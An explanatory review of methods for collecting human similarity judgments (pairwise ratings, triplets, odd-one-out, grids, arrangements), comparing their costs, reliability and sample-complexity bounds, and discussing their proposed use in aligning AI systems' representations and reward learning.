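# Collecting Human Similarity Judgments at Scale: Cost, Reliability and Use in AI Alignment

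## What similarity judgments measure and why AI researchers collect them

A similarity judgment is a person's answer about how alike two or more things are. Psychologists have long used these judgments to make maps that place similar things close together. AI researchers collect them partly to check whether a neural network sorts images or words the way people do, and partly because they hope a network that does will be easier to align, or train to act as people want.

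Similarity judgments are evidence about a person's conceptual structure, which is the pattern of likenesses and differences that the person sees among things. For example, someone who eats widely sees tiramisu as very similar to cheesecake, less similar to fruit salad and much less similar to steak. Nobody can observe this pattern directly. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how cognitive scientists treat people as black boxes and infer their conceptual structure from behaviour. The survey traces the problem back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people experience the same colours differently. Asking people to list the features they use is not always reliable, because they may be unable to break their own view into nameable parts. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raises this difficulty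 about people who teach robots.

Comparisons don't require people to name anything. When a person picks the odd one out of three images, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) treats the other two as closer to each other in that person's concept space than either is to the one picked. A single answer carries little information, and it depends on which items are shown together. For example, steak and roast chicken go together when the third dish is a cake, but less surely when it is fried chicken. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* therefore defines the perceived similarity of two images as the probability that people put them together as the third image varies. The answers do seem to reflect something stable. According to *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, the similarities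 that people perceive in pictures and in language converge on one relational structure, regardless of the pictures' surface appearance.

### A map of 100 foods

Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) provide a running example in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*. They used 100 photographs of dishes from a recipe site and paid online workers to pick the dishes that "taste most similar" to a given one. Each dish is an item, meaning one of the *n* things being compared, so here *n* = 100. Each answer amounts to a statement such as "the tiramisu is more like the cheesecake than like the steak".

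A program then searches for an embedding that fits the answers. An embedding assigns each item a point with *d* coordinates, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With *d* = 2, the points can be printed as a map. On the map that Wilber and colleagues printed, the desserts are together in the top left, the meats are near one another, and so are the salads. The program used only the workers' comparisons, without photographs or category names.

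*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) treats the items as points x₁ to xₙ in *d*-dimensional space and the answers as noisy. It assumes that people choose "i is closer to j than to k" more than half the time exactly when x_i is nearer to x_j than to x_k. The task is to work back from the answers to the points. Sliding or rotating the whole map leaves the distances unchanged, so the answers can't determine its position or orientation. If the desserts sit together in the top left, only their closeness to one another is informative. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) makes the same point about embeddings in general, that the information about an item lies in its relations to all the others.

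An axis of such a map may not correspond to any property a person could name. Some fitting methods make the axes easier to interpret, for instance by ruling out negative coordinates and favouring zeros. A food map fitted this way might have an axis for sweetness. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses an embedding of this type with 66 dimensions, including "red", "round" and "animal-related".

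Maps are attractive because they condense many similarity judgments into a few numbers. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 dishes, and Wilber and colleagues count 485,100 distinct questions of the form "is A more like B or more like C?" (an anchored triplet). A flat map has only 200 coordinates, two for each dish. If the map is good, those coordinates predict the answers to nearly all of the questions, including those no worker was asked.

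### From rank orders to crowdsourcing

Multidimensional scaling is the family of techniques for making these maps. Davison's *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications* dates its literature in psychology to 1938, and Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* quotes the judgment that Warren Torgerson produced the first fully workable method in 1952. Torgerson's method converted people's responses into distances using a rule chosen beforehand, then calculated the points from those distances.

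The conversion was the weak point, as Gösta Ekman's well-known 1954 dataset shows. According to RDocumentation, 31 people rated pairs of 14 colours from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). It is unclear whether the step from 0 to 1 covers as much perceived difference as the step from 3 to 4, or whether two raters mean the same thing by a 2.

Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) removed the need for the conversion. His program could reconstruct the points without knowing the function that related similarity to distance. It assumed only that the function was monotonic, so that more similar pairs were always closer together. The program moved the points until the rank order of the distances was as close as possible to the reverse of the rank order of the similarities, and it looked for the smallest number of dimensions that gave an acceptable fit. Shepard later recalled, in a passage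 that Meulman reproduces, that the procedure first settled on a stable arrangement at 2.33 p.m. on 17 March 1961.

His colleague at Bell Telephone Laboratories, Joseph Kruskal, turned this into a problem of statistical fitting. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, complained that earlier work had left vague in what sense distances and dissimilarities should correspond, and defined a measure of how badly a map fails. In its raw form this measure, which Kruskal named stress, is

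stress = Σ (d̂_ij − d_ij)²

Here d_ij is the distance between items i and j on the map, and the d̂_ij are the numbers closest to those distances that keep the order people gave. A map that reproduces the order perfectly has a stress of zero. The program moves the points step by step to lower the stress. According to Davison, psychologists began to use scaling frequently only with these papers by Shepard and Kruskal.

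The method was hard to extend afterwards because it required so many judgments. Fourteen colours make 91 pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so the 1,854 object images used in some current studies would make about 1.7 million. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites this poor scaling as the reason the early work covered far fewer concepts than people have.

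Online labour markets let researchers collect judgments they could not previously afford. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, gave anchored triplets to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, in batches of 50 that took about two minutes. They preferred comparisons to numerical ratings because comparisons tire people less and avoid the need to reconcile different people's scales. When workers compared pictures of the 26 lower-case letters, the resulting embedding separated vowels from consonants, a distinction that is not in the pixels and that no image-analysis program of the time could have supplied.

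Datasets have since grown by orders of magnitude. The 66-dimensional embedding of 1,854 objects was built from 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments, and *Core dimensions of human material perception* derives 36 dimensions from more than 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials.

### What AI researchers want from the data

Researchers collect similarity judgments partly to measure how closely a neural network's internal representations match people's. They can use the distances between a network's representations of three images to pick the odd one out, then count how often people agree. *Human alignment of neural network representations* does this for a wide range of image models. Larger models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, classify images better without consistently coming closer to human similarity judgments. Models trained on images paired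 with text, or on larger and more varied classification datasets, come substantially closer. Evidently a model can improve at a task without its representations becoming more human-like, so researchers need similarity judgments, or something like them, to measure that likeness.

The more ambitious use of similarity judgments is in training AI systems, where preference labels are an established alternative. A preference label records which of two outputs or behaviours a person thinks is better, such as two replies or two paths of a robot's arm. A reward model learns from many such labels to score any output, and developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Muttenthaler and colleagues describe it as widely used, but note that the right kind of feedback for building a reward model remains an open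 question.

Reward models commonly connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. A has a 50% chance of being preferred when the rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

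Similarity judgments can be modeled with nearly the same mathematics as preference labels. One rule that Jain and colleagues consider also makes the probability of answering "i is closer to j than to k" a logistic function, in this case of the difference between two squared distances. Both kinds of data are noisy choices between alternatives, but preference labels on the 100 foods place each dish on a scale from worse to better, while similarity judgments place it on a map that doesn't show which dishes people prefer.

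### The proposal

Bobu and colleagues argue for similarity judgments using the example of a household robot that carries coffee. On some days its owner wants the mug kept low over the table in case it slips; on others a steaming meal is in the way and the owner wants the robot to keep well clear of it. The reward varies by day and by person, but the features behind it, such as height above the table or distance from the laptop, stay the same. A robot that has to learn both the features and their weights from preference labels can easily learn spurious patterns in the data and then fail in a new setting. Bobu and colleagues propose teaching the features separately. People look at three of the robot's movements and say which two are most alike, and the robot learns a representation from their answers. It then has to learn only how each person weighs those features, which should take fewer preference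 labels.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, focus more on how an AI system generalizes from a lesson. In their example, an assistant steals some candy and receives a penalty. Its user wants it to learn to avoid other harmful acts too, without committing each one first. Whether it does depends on which acts it treats as similar to stealing candy.

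For one standard type of learner, Gaussian process regression, Wynn and colleagues can write the dependence down. The learner's estimate for new actions is

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the scores a person has already given, K holds the similarities among the actions with scores, and K* holds the similarities between those actions and the new ones. In effect each estimate is a weighted sum of the old scores, and similarity sets the weights. Replace the person's similarities with different ones and the estimates go wrong. Under simplifying assumptions (for instance, that all the actions with scores are equally alike), Wynn and colleagues show that the error grows steadily as the two sets of similarities diverge, and that a mistake in K* does more harm than a mistake of the same size in K. In terms of the foods, a system that files tiramisu next to steak will apply to the tiramisu whatever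 it has just learned about steak.

### The doubt

In the same formula, similarity judgments supply K and K*. What the person wants enters only through y, which comes from asking about preferences. Two diners could give identical answers to all 485,100 comparisons and still order different meals, because one loves desserts and the other avoids sugar. Supporters of the proposal accept this limit. Wynn and colleagues call a human-like representation "helpful (although not sufficient)", and Muttenthaler and colleagues write that it is neither a prerequisite for human-like outputs nor a guarantee of them. Their example is two sorting algorithms that work quite differently inside but return the same sorted list.

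A similarity map records only the differences that mattered to the question people answered. Two biscuits that taste the same will sit side by side on a map of taste even if one contains peanuts. A system that generalises between neighbours on that map is worse for someone with a peanut allergy than one that does not generalise at all. People's preferences can also influence their similarity judgments. Some participants told Bobu and colleagues that they struggled to trade off one feature against another when judging which movements were alike, and the researchers concede that such answers may not be entirely free of preference. If so, a map built from one group's answers may carry that group's priorities into a system meant for other people.

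None of this refutes the proposal, which was only ever to use fewer preference labels. But similarity judgments also cost money, so collecting them saves money overall only if the map captures the differences that people's preferences depend on and is used to learn enough later preferences. Early experiments tentatively support the proposal, though Bobu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit with real people than with simulated ones.

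### The decisions a study has to make

Much of the outcome depends on choices that researchers make before and after the asking. For the 100 foods they come in roughly this order:

1. Which likeness to ask about, and in what format. Dishes can be alike in taste, looks, ingredients or the occasions they suit. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had separate groups judge the same 190 objects by appearance, by function and use, or by where one would find them, in order to build a separate model of each.
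2. How many answers to collect, given that 485,100 is out of the question for most budgets and 200 coordinates should not need anything like that many.
3. Which comparisons to show: a random sample, or questions that a program picks in the light of earlier answers.
4. How to fit the map and how many dimensions to allow it.
5. How much of the fitted map to believe, since the answers may settle which dishes form a group and leave the distances between groups loose.
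6. How to measure the reliability of the answers, so that a poor prediction can count against the map or against the workers, as the case may be.
7. Whether one map will serve for everybody, vegetarians and children included, and for breakfast as well as dinner.
8. Whether to fit a model to the human answers and let it produce many more artificial ones.
9. What the whole will cost, and whether the same money would buy more if the researchers simply asked people which dish they would rather have.

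## Choosing the question to ask

Wilber and colleagues asked people which foods taste similar. If they had asked which foods look similar, tiramisu might have ended up near meat loaf. Researchers differ in how precisely they specify the kind of similarity they want judged. *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database* told participants to use only visual information and ignore what each object was for, but acknowledged that some may not have complied. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* gave the workers who judged its 1,854 object images no instructions about what makes an object the odd one out. Open wording shows which features people use by default, but it won't reliably produce a map of taste.

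Researchers also have to choose a question format. Some formats give one fact per answer and others give dozens, though the dozens are less informative than you would expect from their number.

### Rating pairs

A pairwise rating is a number for how alike two items are, usually on a scale of five to nine steps. It directly estimates the distance between those two items. Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014), in *Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design*, timed online workers at about 3.3 seconds per rating on a five-point scale and 3.6 seconds on a nine-point scale. Rating every pair takes many judgments, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

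Aminoff, Toneva and colleagues (2015), in *Applying artificial vision models to human scene understanding*, paid this price in full. They wanted to compare brain activity with perceived similarity for 100 photographs of scenes, so they collected 20 ratings for each of the 4,950 pairs. That made 99,000 ratings from 567 workers, or about 90 hours of work at the pace Demiralp and colleagues measured. For 1,854 images the number of pairs is

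1,854 × 1,853 / 2 = 1,717,731

Twenty ratings of each would come to 34 million ratings and about 31,000 hours. Even one rating per pair would take nearly 1,600 hours.

Much of this effort goes into pairs that have little in common. Workers in the scene study rated pairs from 1 ("completely different") to 7 ("very similar"), and low ratings so outnumbered the rest that Aminoff and colleagues took logarithms before averaging. When ratings cluster at the bottom of the scale like this, they can't distinguish fairly different scenes from very different ones.

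People may also change how they use the scale during a session. Verheyen, White and Storms (2020), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating Method*, point out that raters who see only two items at a time discover the full range of differences late, which makes their first ratings unrepresentative. One remedy is to keep all the items on screen and highlight the pair to rate. Another, suggested by Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) in *Inverse MDS*, is to have people arrange the pairs along a line from similar to dissimilar, with their earlier placements visible. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used this format for pairs of faces. The format only suits small sets, since 12 items already make 66 pairs to fit along the line.

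Still, ratings provide more information than the number of pairs suggests. Someone who rates A and B at 6 and A and C at 3 has in effect answered the anchored triplet "is A more like B or more like C?". A complete set of 4,950 ratings therefore implies an answer to all 485,100 anchored triplets among 100 items, apart from ties. It also records how large the differences are. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that averaged ratings directly form a table of similarities, whereas odd-one-out judgments do not. One person's ratings are also usable alone. According to *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning*, odd-one-out judgments give graded similarities only after researchers combine many people's answers or repeat the questions. These are strong reasons to use ratings for a few dozen items or for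 a study of how individuals differ.

### Comparing three items

In an anchored triplet, A is the reference item and B and C are the candidates. If the person picks B, the answer gives one inequality:

d(A,B) < d(A,C)

Workers in the study by Demiralp and colleagues took about 2.5 seconds per question, less than for a rating, and did not need to agree on what a rating of 4 means. *Human alignment of neural network representations* points out that people also do not need conscious access to the degree of similarity. A person can be sure that tiramisu is more like cheesecake than like steak without knowing how much more.

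The format has remained popular for words and images. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) uses 2,555 anchored triplets of words, each with at least 17 answers, and *AlignFace* (2026) uses triplets made of a face and two edited versions of it. *AlignFace* discards triplets on which opinion was split between 30% and 70%. This gives cleaner labels, but a map fitted without these triplets loses information, because a split vote is evidence that two distances are nearly equal.

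An odd-one-out judgment has no reference item. Suppose a person sees tiramisu (i), cheesecake (j) and steak (k), and picks the steak. That answer gives two inequalities:

d(i,j) < d(i,k)

d(i,j) < d(j,k)

When a participant picks steak as the odd one out from tiramisu, cheesecake and steak, the choice answers two anchored triplets. With tiramisu as the reference, cheesecake is closer than steak, and with cheesecake as the reference, tiramisu is closer than steak. The choice doesn't show whether steak is closer to tiramisu or to cheesecake. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) therefore counts each odd-one-out judgment as two anchored triplets. Its 16 items make 560 sets of three, and each participant went through all the sets eight times, giving 4,480 odd-one-out judgments, or 8,960 anchored triplets.

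This two-for-one exchange assumes that the person judged all three pairs by the same standard of likeness. People don't always share a standard, and one person may not use the same standard throughout. *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three dogs. A worker who looks at coat colour pairs the middle dog with one neighbour, a worker who looks at face shape pairs it with the other, and neither is wrong. The third item can also change the standard. Kriegeskorte and Mur mention that a cat and a dog might seem more alike when a bird is added.

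The two inequalities from an odd-one-out judgment are not necessarily more useful than the one from an anchored triplet. Demiralp and colleagues imagine three items with d(A,B) = 0.1, d(A,C) = 0.8 and d(B,C) = 0.9. Asked for the odd one out, nearly everyone will say C, and the researcher learns that A and B are close. An anchored triplet with C as the reference makes people choose whether A or B is closer to C, which the odd-one-out question never requires, and so reveals the much finer difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

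There is also an argument that odd-one-out judgments capture more detail. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary for "VICE"*, speculate that a reference item draws attention to its most prominent feature. With a lemon as the reference, people might just look for the yellower candidate. Without a reference, they have to compare three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to be enough. Evidence from Demiralp and colleagues points the other way, at least for simple symbols. When workers compared coloured shapes, odd-one-out judgments produced clusters by shape alone, while anchored triplets produced clusters by both shape and colour. It is unclear whether this holds for photographs of objects, which differ in many more ways.

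Careless workers can be identified by the positions they click. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues excluded workers who had answered at least 200 questions and picked the same one of the three positions more than 40% of the time, when a third would be normal. They also excluded workers who repeatedly answered too fast.

### Picking from a grid

The 100 foods came from a format that collects many anchored triplets at once. A worker sees a reference dish beside a grid of *m* others and clicks on the *k* that taste most similar to it. Each chosen dish is then closer to the reference than each of the m − k dishes left over, so one screen gives

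k(m − k)

anchored triplets. Choosing 4 from 16 gives 4 × 12 = 48. For a given grid the number is largest when k is half of m.

Wilber and colleagues tried grids of 4, 8, 12 and 16 dishes, with 1, 2 or 4 choices, and paid one cent per screen regardless of its size. They fitted a reference map to the answers from all the grids. For each kind of screen, they then built a new map from one dollar's worth of answers and measured the share of the reference map's triplets that it got wrong. Guessing would get about half of them wrong.

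| Screen | Anchored triplets per screen | Median seconds per screen | Error after $1 | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 2 from 4 | 4 | 3.45 | 0.369 | $10.45 |
| Choose 4 from 8 | 16 | 7.65 | 0.273 | $4.71 |
| Choose 4 from 12 | 32 | 8.67 | 0.235 | $4.15 |
| Choose 4 from 16 | 48 | 9.59 | 0.231 | $3.76 |
| Choose 1 from 16 | 15 | 6.72 | 0.413 | $5.36 |
| Single random triplets (simulated) | 1 | – | 0.477 | – |

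Wilber and colleagues published a map made from 408 of the largest screens, which cost $5.10. A map made from 408 single triplets cost the same but had a steak among the desserts. Wilber and colleagues report that $0.75 of 16-dish screens gave a map as good as $5.00 of single triplets, a saving of more than sixfold.

That figure depends on the flat rate, under which workers on the largest grid earned about a third as much per hour as workers on the smallest. A single triplet presumably takes between 2.5 seconds, as in the study by Demiralp and colleagues, and 3.5 seconds, as on the smallest grid. If both tasks paid the same hourly wage, a single triplet would cost far less than a 16-dish screen, and the saving would shrink to roughly twofold. The baseline is also artificial because nobody answered the single triplets. Wilber and colleagues took the answers from the reference map, which kept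 human error out of the baseline but also meant scoring it against a map made from grids.

The table also shows that the number of triplets per screen is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting map. Choosing 1 from 16 gives almost as many triplets as choosing 4 from 8, but a much worse map. The map is even worse than the one from choosing 2 from 4, which gives only four triplets per screen.

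Triplets from one grid are less useful than the same number collected independently because they all come from a few clicks. A worker can choose 4 dishes from 16 in 1,820 ways, so a screen yields 48 triplets but can't convey more information than 11 yes-or-no answers (2¹¹ is 2,048). Each triplet compares a chosen dish with an unchosen one, so the worker's answer doesn't rank dishes within the chosen four or within the other twelve. A single wrong click can also spoil up to 12 triplets.

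Wilber and colleagues found a further loss that would remain even if workers made no mistakes. A chosen dish appears in 12 of the 48 triplets and an unchosen one in 4, so dishes that resemble many others appear more often. Among 59,520 triplets, each dish appeared about 1,785 times on average, with a standard deviation of 187 for grids and 35.5 for random triplets. The map will therefore place some dishes more accurately than others. In simulations with error-free workers, random triplets gave a better map than grids for the same number of triplets, but grids gave a better one for the same number of screens.

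Ranking is similar to the grid. In *A psychophysics paradigm*, people rank eight items by similarity to a reference in the centre of the screen. Each ranking orders every pair of the eight and so gives 28 anchored triplets, compared with 16 for choosing 4 from 8, but people have to make finer distinctions.

### Arranging items on a screen

People can also make the map themselves, by dragging pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together. For the PiCS database, participants arranged 36 objects at a time, which gives 630 distances per screen. As with grids, these are not separate judgments, because they all come from 36 positions with only 72 coordinates. Moving a picture towards one neighbour also changes its distance from the other 34, and Verheyen and colleagues suspect that people often don't consider this.

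Verheyen and colleagues compared rating pairs of pictures with arranging them, using 48 students and pictures of birds, vegetables, vehicles and sports, 16 of each. Rating all 120 pairs in a category took just over seven minutes, while arranging the 16 pictures took just over three. But the arrangements differed more from person to person. Matching the reliability of 24 people's ratings would have taken about 84 people's arrangements, or over four hours of work compared with about three for the ratings. For a reliability of 0.80, a common minimum in psychology, they estimated that both methods would take about the same total time. Arrangement didn't save total time with larger sets either. With 24 vehicles, it was 2.9 times faster but needed 4.5 times as many people, and with 32 birds it was 3.2 times faster and needed 3.2 times as many.

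A flat screen also limits what people can express. Four items that are all equally different from one another can't be placed correctly, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another. Arrangements can be inaccurate even for simple items. When Demiralp and colleagues asked people to compare circles, the ratings and anchored triplets implied that perceived size grows more slowly than area, as earlier research had found, but the arrangements implied that it grows faster.

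Verheyen and colleagues found a related bias for everyday categories. People's ratings contained many large differences and few small ones, a pattern typical of tight groups that are all far apart. Their individual arrangements leaned toward the opposite pattern, which is typical of distances in a continuous space. Averaging over people removed most of this discrepancy, and the averaged data from the two formats correlated at 0.87 to 0.95. The bias may therefore do little harm to a map of the average person, but it is a serious problem for maps of individuals.

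Kriegeskorte and Mur's multi-arrangement method addresses the two-dimensional limit of a flat screen. A person first arranges all the items, then a series of subsets chosen by a program. The program favours pairs whose distances have the weakest evidence. These are often pairs that the person placed close together, because a small slip of the mouse is large relative to the distance between them. If all the desserts are crowded into one corner, the next screen might contain only desserts, which the person spreads over the whole area. Only the ratios between distances on a screen count, so the program rescales the screens to match and averages the distances. The combined distances can reflect more than two dimensions.

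In a small test, four people judged 12 shapes on two different days. Their multi-arrangement results correlated at 0.93 between the days, about the same as for ratings, and at 0.85 to 0.89 with two rating methods. Kriegeskorte and Mur also report using the method for 96 object images, which would have required rating 4,560 pairs. But Verheyen and colleagues found that arranging several subsets did not remove the spatial bias. Rescaling also can't help if the other items present change which of two items seems closer to a third.

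Arrangements and ratings can be combined. For *SOLID*, a collection of 3,498 object images in 201 sets, people arranged the images within each set. Distances from different arrangements are not comparable, so the researchers had people rate sample pairs from every set and used the ratings to put all the sets on one scale. In a later memory test, the further apart two images were on this scale, the better people could tell the one they had seen from the other.

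### The same items in several formats

Demiralp and colleagues made the most direct comparison of formats. They gave the same shapes, colours, circle sizes and combinations of these to 600 workers, with 20 workers for each format and set of items. The figures below are for the sets of ten items. Agreement with other formats is the average rank correlation between one format's table of distances and those from the other formats, across all the sets.

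| Format | Seconds per answer | Seconds per person for the whole task | Agreement with other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 3.3 | 181 | 0.89 |
| Nine-point rating | 3.6 | 200 | 0.89 |
| Anchored triplet | 2.5 | 346 | 0.89 |
| Odd-one-out judgment | 3.2 | 439 | 0.87 |
| Single arrangement | – | 43 | 0.77 |

Demiralp and colleagues recommend anchored triplets unless time or money rules them out. Results from anchored triplets varied least between people and changed least when the researchers dropped some participants. They also best predicted how people would judge combinations, such as coloured shapes, from how they judged shapes and colours separately.

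The experiment makes a good case against relying on a single arrangement, but it doesn't show that triplets beat ratings for the same amount of work. Workers spent nearly twice as long on the triplets as on the five-point ratings, and three times as long for sets of 16. More ratings from more people might have closed the gap. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's triplets before comparing people, which may have smoothed out some of the variation, whereas they barely processed the ratings. However, the raters had an unusual advantage because they could see and revise all their earlier ratings.

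Different formats also measure somewhat different things. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, compares eight tasks with 100 online participants each. For photographs of natural objects, reaction-time tasks captured mainly visual features, sorting tasks mainly meaning, and choice tasks both. The differences were smaller for abstract shapes. A researcher testing whether a neural network groups objects by meaning could therefore get a different answer by switching formats, even with the same people and pictures.

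| Purpose | Suitable format | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All the similarities among a few dozen items, or differences between individuals | Pairwise ratings, with all the items in view | People use the scale differently, and low ratings pile up |
| Fine distinctions between items, without a rating scale | Anchored triplets | The reference may draw attention to a single feature |
| Broad groupings in a large and varied set | Odd-one-out judgments | The third item can change the standard, and fine differences are lost |
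| A usable map of about 100 items on a small budget | Choosing several items from a grid | Triplets from one screen overlap, and some items appear too rarely |
| A quick first look at a set | Single arrangement | The screen allows only two dimensions, and people vary more |
| A detailed map of up to about 100 items from each person | Multi-arrangement | The spatial bias remains, and the set on screen affects the answers |
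| Many separate sets on one common scale | Arrangement within sets, then ratings of sample pairs | The common scale rests on a few pairs from each set |

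## How many judgments are needed

With a large set of items, nobody can ask every question. THINGS is a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and any three of them make an odd-one-out question. That gives

1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6 = 1,060,412,604

questions. Online workers took a median of 2.8 seconds over each one in the study by Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. At that pace, one answer to every question would take about 840,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. Hebart and colleagues kept 4.70 million answers, about 0.44% of the total.

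Most of the theory about how many judgments are needed is about prediction, or how often a fitted map gives the same answer as a person to a new question. A map can predict well and still get some distances between items wrong.

### Why a small share of the questions is enough

Answers constrain one another. Suppose a person finds tiramisu more like cheesecake than like steak, and steak more like tiramisu than like cheesecake. Then

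d(tiramisu, cheesecake) < d(tiramisu, steak) < d(steak, cheesecake)

and there is no need to ask whether cheesecake is more like tiramisu or steak. Three questions with two possible answers each have 2³ = 8 combinations of answers, but three distances can only come in six different orders, so two of the combinations are impossible.

The answers to some anchored triplets limit the possible answers to others. If each distance between two items is drawn as a dot, and each anchored triplet as a line joining the two distances it compares, any set with as many lines as dots contains a loop. Answers that run round a loop (a < b, b < c, c < a) contradict one another. The 1,854 objects have 3.18 billion anchored triplets but only 1,717,731 distances, so any 1,717,731 of the triplets include a loop. This holds even if perceived distances follow no geometry. For such arbitrary distances between n items,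 *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of answers needed for good prediction grows as n², although the number of possible questions grows as n³.

A map with few dimensions constrains the answers much more. In 66 dimensions, all 1.7 million distances follow from 1,854 × 66 = 122,364 coordinates, so answers about some pairs carry information about others. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, using the first 1.45 million THINGS answers. They chose 48 objects from different categories, removed every question that included two or more of them, and fitted the map again, so that only comparisons with the other 1,806 objects determined where each of the 48 was placed. The new map's predicted similarities for pairs among the 48 still correlated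 at 0.90 with similarities from a separate set of 43,200 answers, which covered every possible question about those 48 objects.

### A bound for random questions

Jain and colleagues worked out how prediction error shrinks as the number of answers grows. They assume that researchers draw anchored triplets independently and uniformly from all possible triplets, and that errors in the answers are independent. Their bound on prediction error doesn't require a particular link function, the rule that turns a difference in distances into the probability of an answer.

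They describe a map by its Gram matrix G, in which the entry G_ij is the inner product of the positions of items i and j. This is convenient because the difference between two squared distances is just a sum of entries of G:

‖x_i − x_j‖² − ‖x_i − x_k‖² = G_jj − 2G_ij − G_kk + 2G_ik

Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Ĝ) − R(G*) ≤ (4Lλ / |S|) · (√(18 |S| ln n / n) + (√3/3) ln n) + Lγ √(288 ln(2/δ) / |S|)

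The symbols mean the following:

- |S| is the number of answers and n the number of items.
- G* is the true map, and Ĝ is the map that best fits the collected answers.
- R(G) is the average loss of map G on a random new question. With the logistic loss, for instance, a map loses little when it gave a high probability to the answer the person chose.
- L limits how fast the loss can change as the difference between the squared distances changes. For the logistic loss, L = 1.
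- γ is the largest entry allowed in G, so no point can lie further than √γ from the centre of the map.
- λ is a limit on the nuclear norm of G, which for a Gram matrix is the sum of the squared distances of all the points from the centre.

The left-hand side is the price of having only a finite sample: the extra loss of the fitted map compared with the true one. The number of dimensions does not appear yet. Jain and colleagues bring it in by noting that the nuclear norm of a d-dimensional map is at most √d · nγ. With that value for λ, and with more than a small number of answers, the bound becomes

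R(Ĝ) − R(G*) ≤ 8Lγ √(18 d n ln n / |S|) + Lγ √(288 ln(2/δ) / |S|)

To keep the first term constant, |S| has to grow in proportion to d n ln n.

The proof limits how much Ĝ can overfit. Ĝ fits the collected answers at least as well as G* does, so it can only do worse on new questions if some map's loss on the sample differs from its expected loss on new questions. Its extra loss is at most twice the largest such discrepancy. This largest discrepancy varies little from one sample to the next, which accounts for the last term of the bound. To find its average size, Jain and colleagues replace the answers with coin flips and work out how well the best map could fit them.

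Each question involves only three items, so any one item appears in about 3 out of every n questions. The coin flips for that item mostly cancel out, and what remains grows only as √(|S|/n). The logarithm comes from having to control the noise in all n directions of the matrix at once. Multiplying by λ = √d · nγ and dividing by |S| gives, apart from γ and constants,

√d · n · √(|S| ln n / n) / |S| = √(d n ln n / |S|)

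The step that introduces d is looser than necessary. The nuclear norm is a sum of n squared lengths, each at most γ, so it can't exceed nγ. Using that limit removes d from the bound. Adding dimensions doesn't raise the new bound if all the points stay inside a ball of fixed size, but it can if the points spread out, because γ then grows.

The d n log n scaling has become a rule of thumb. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* uses it to estimate how many triplets are needed to map language-model judgments, and states that this many comparisons are both necessary and sufficient, though Jain and colleagues only conjecture that their bounds are tight.

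For the 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions, d n ln n is about 921,000, which looks comfortable beside 4.7 million answers. But the constants spoil this. With L = γ = 1, the first term is

8 × √(18 × 921,000 / 4,700,000) ≈ 15

A useless map that puts every object on the same point gives each answer a 50% chance, so its logistic loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. A bound of 15 on how far the fitted map's loss can exceed the true map's is therefore no help. Lowering the bound to 0.69 would take about 2.2 billion answers, or about 33 million with the tighter limit on the nuclear norm. The formula shows how the number of answers needed grows with n and d, but it is a poor basis for setting a budget.

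### Counting the possible sets of answers

Alon and colleagues removed the logarithm and proved that, for a fixed level of error, on the order of min(nd, n²) anchored triplets are necessary and sufficient. For 66 dimensions, the smaller term is nd, which is about 122,000.

Their argument counts the sets of answers that a map can produce. The answer to a triplet depends on whether one squared distance is larger than another, which is the sign of a polynomial of degree two in the coordinates. With m questions there are m polynomials in nd unknowns, and a theorem that Warren proved in 1968 limits the number of sign patterns they can show to

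(8em / nd)^(nd)

where e is about 2.718. The number of conceivable sets of answers is 2^m, which grows much faster. At m = 8nd it is 256^(nd), while maps can produce at most 174^(nd) of them. So for any 979,000 questions about the THINGS objects, there are some answers that no 66-dimensional map can reproduce.

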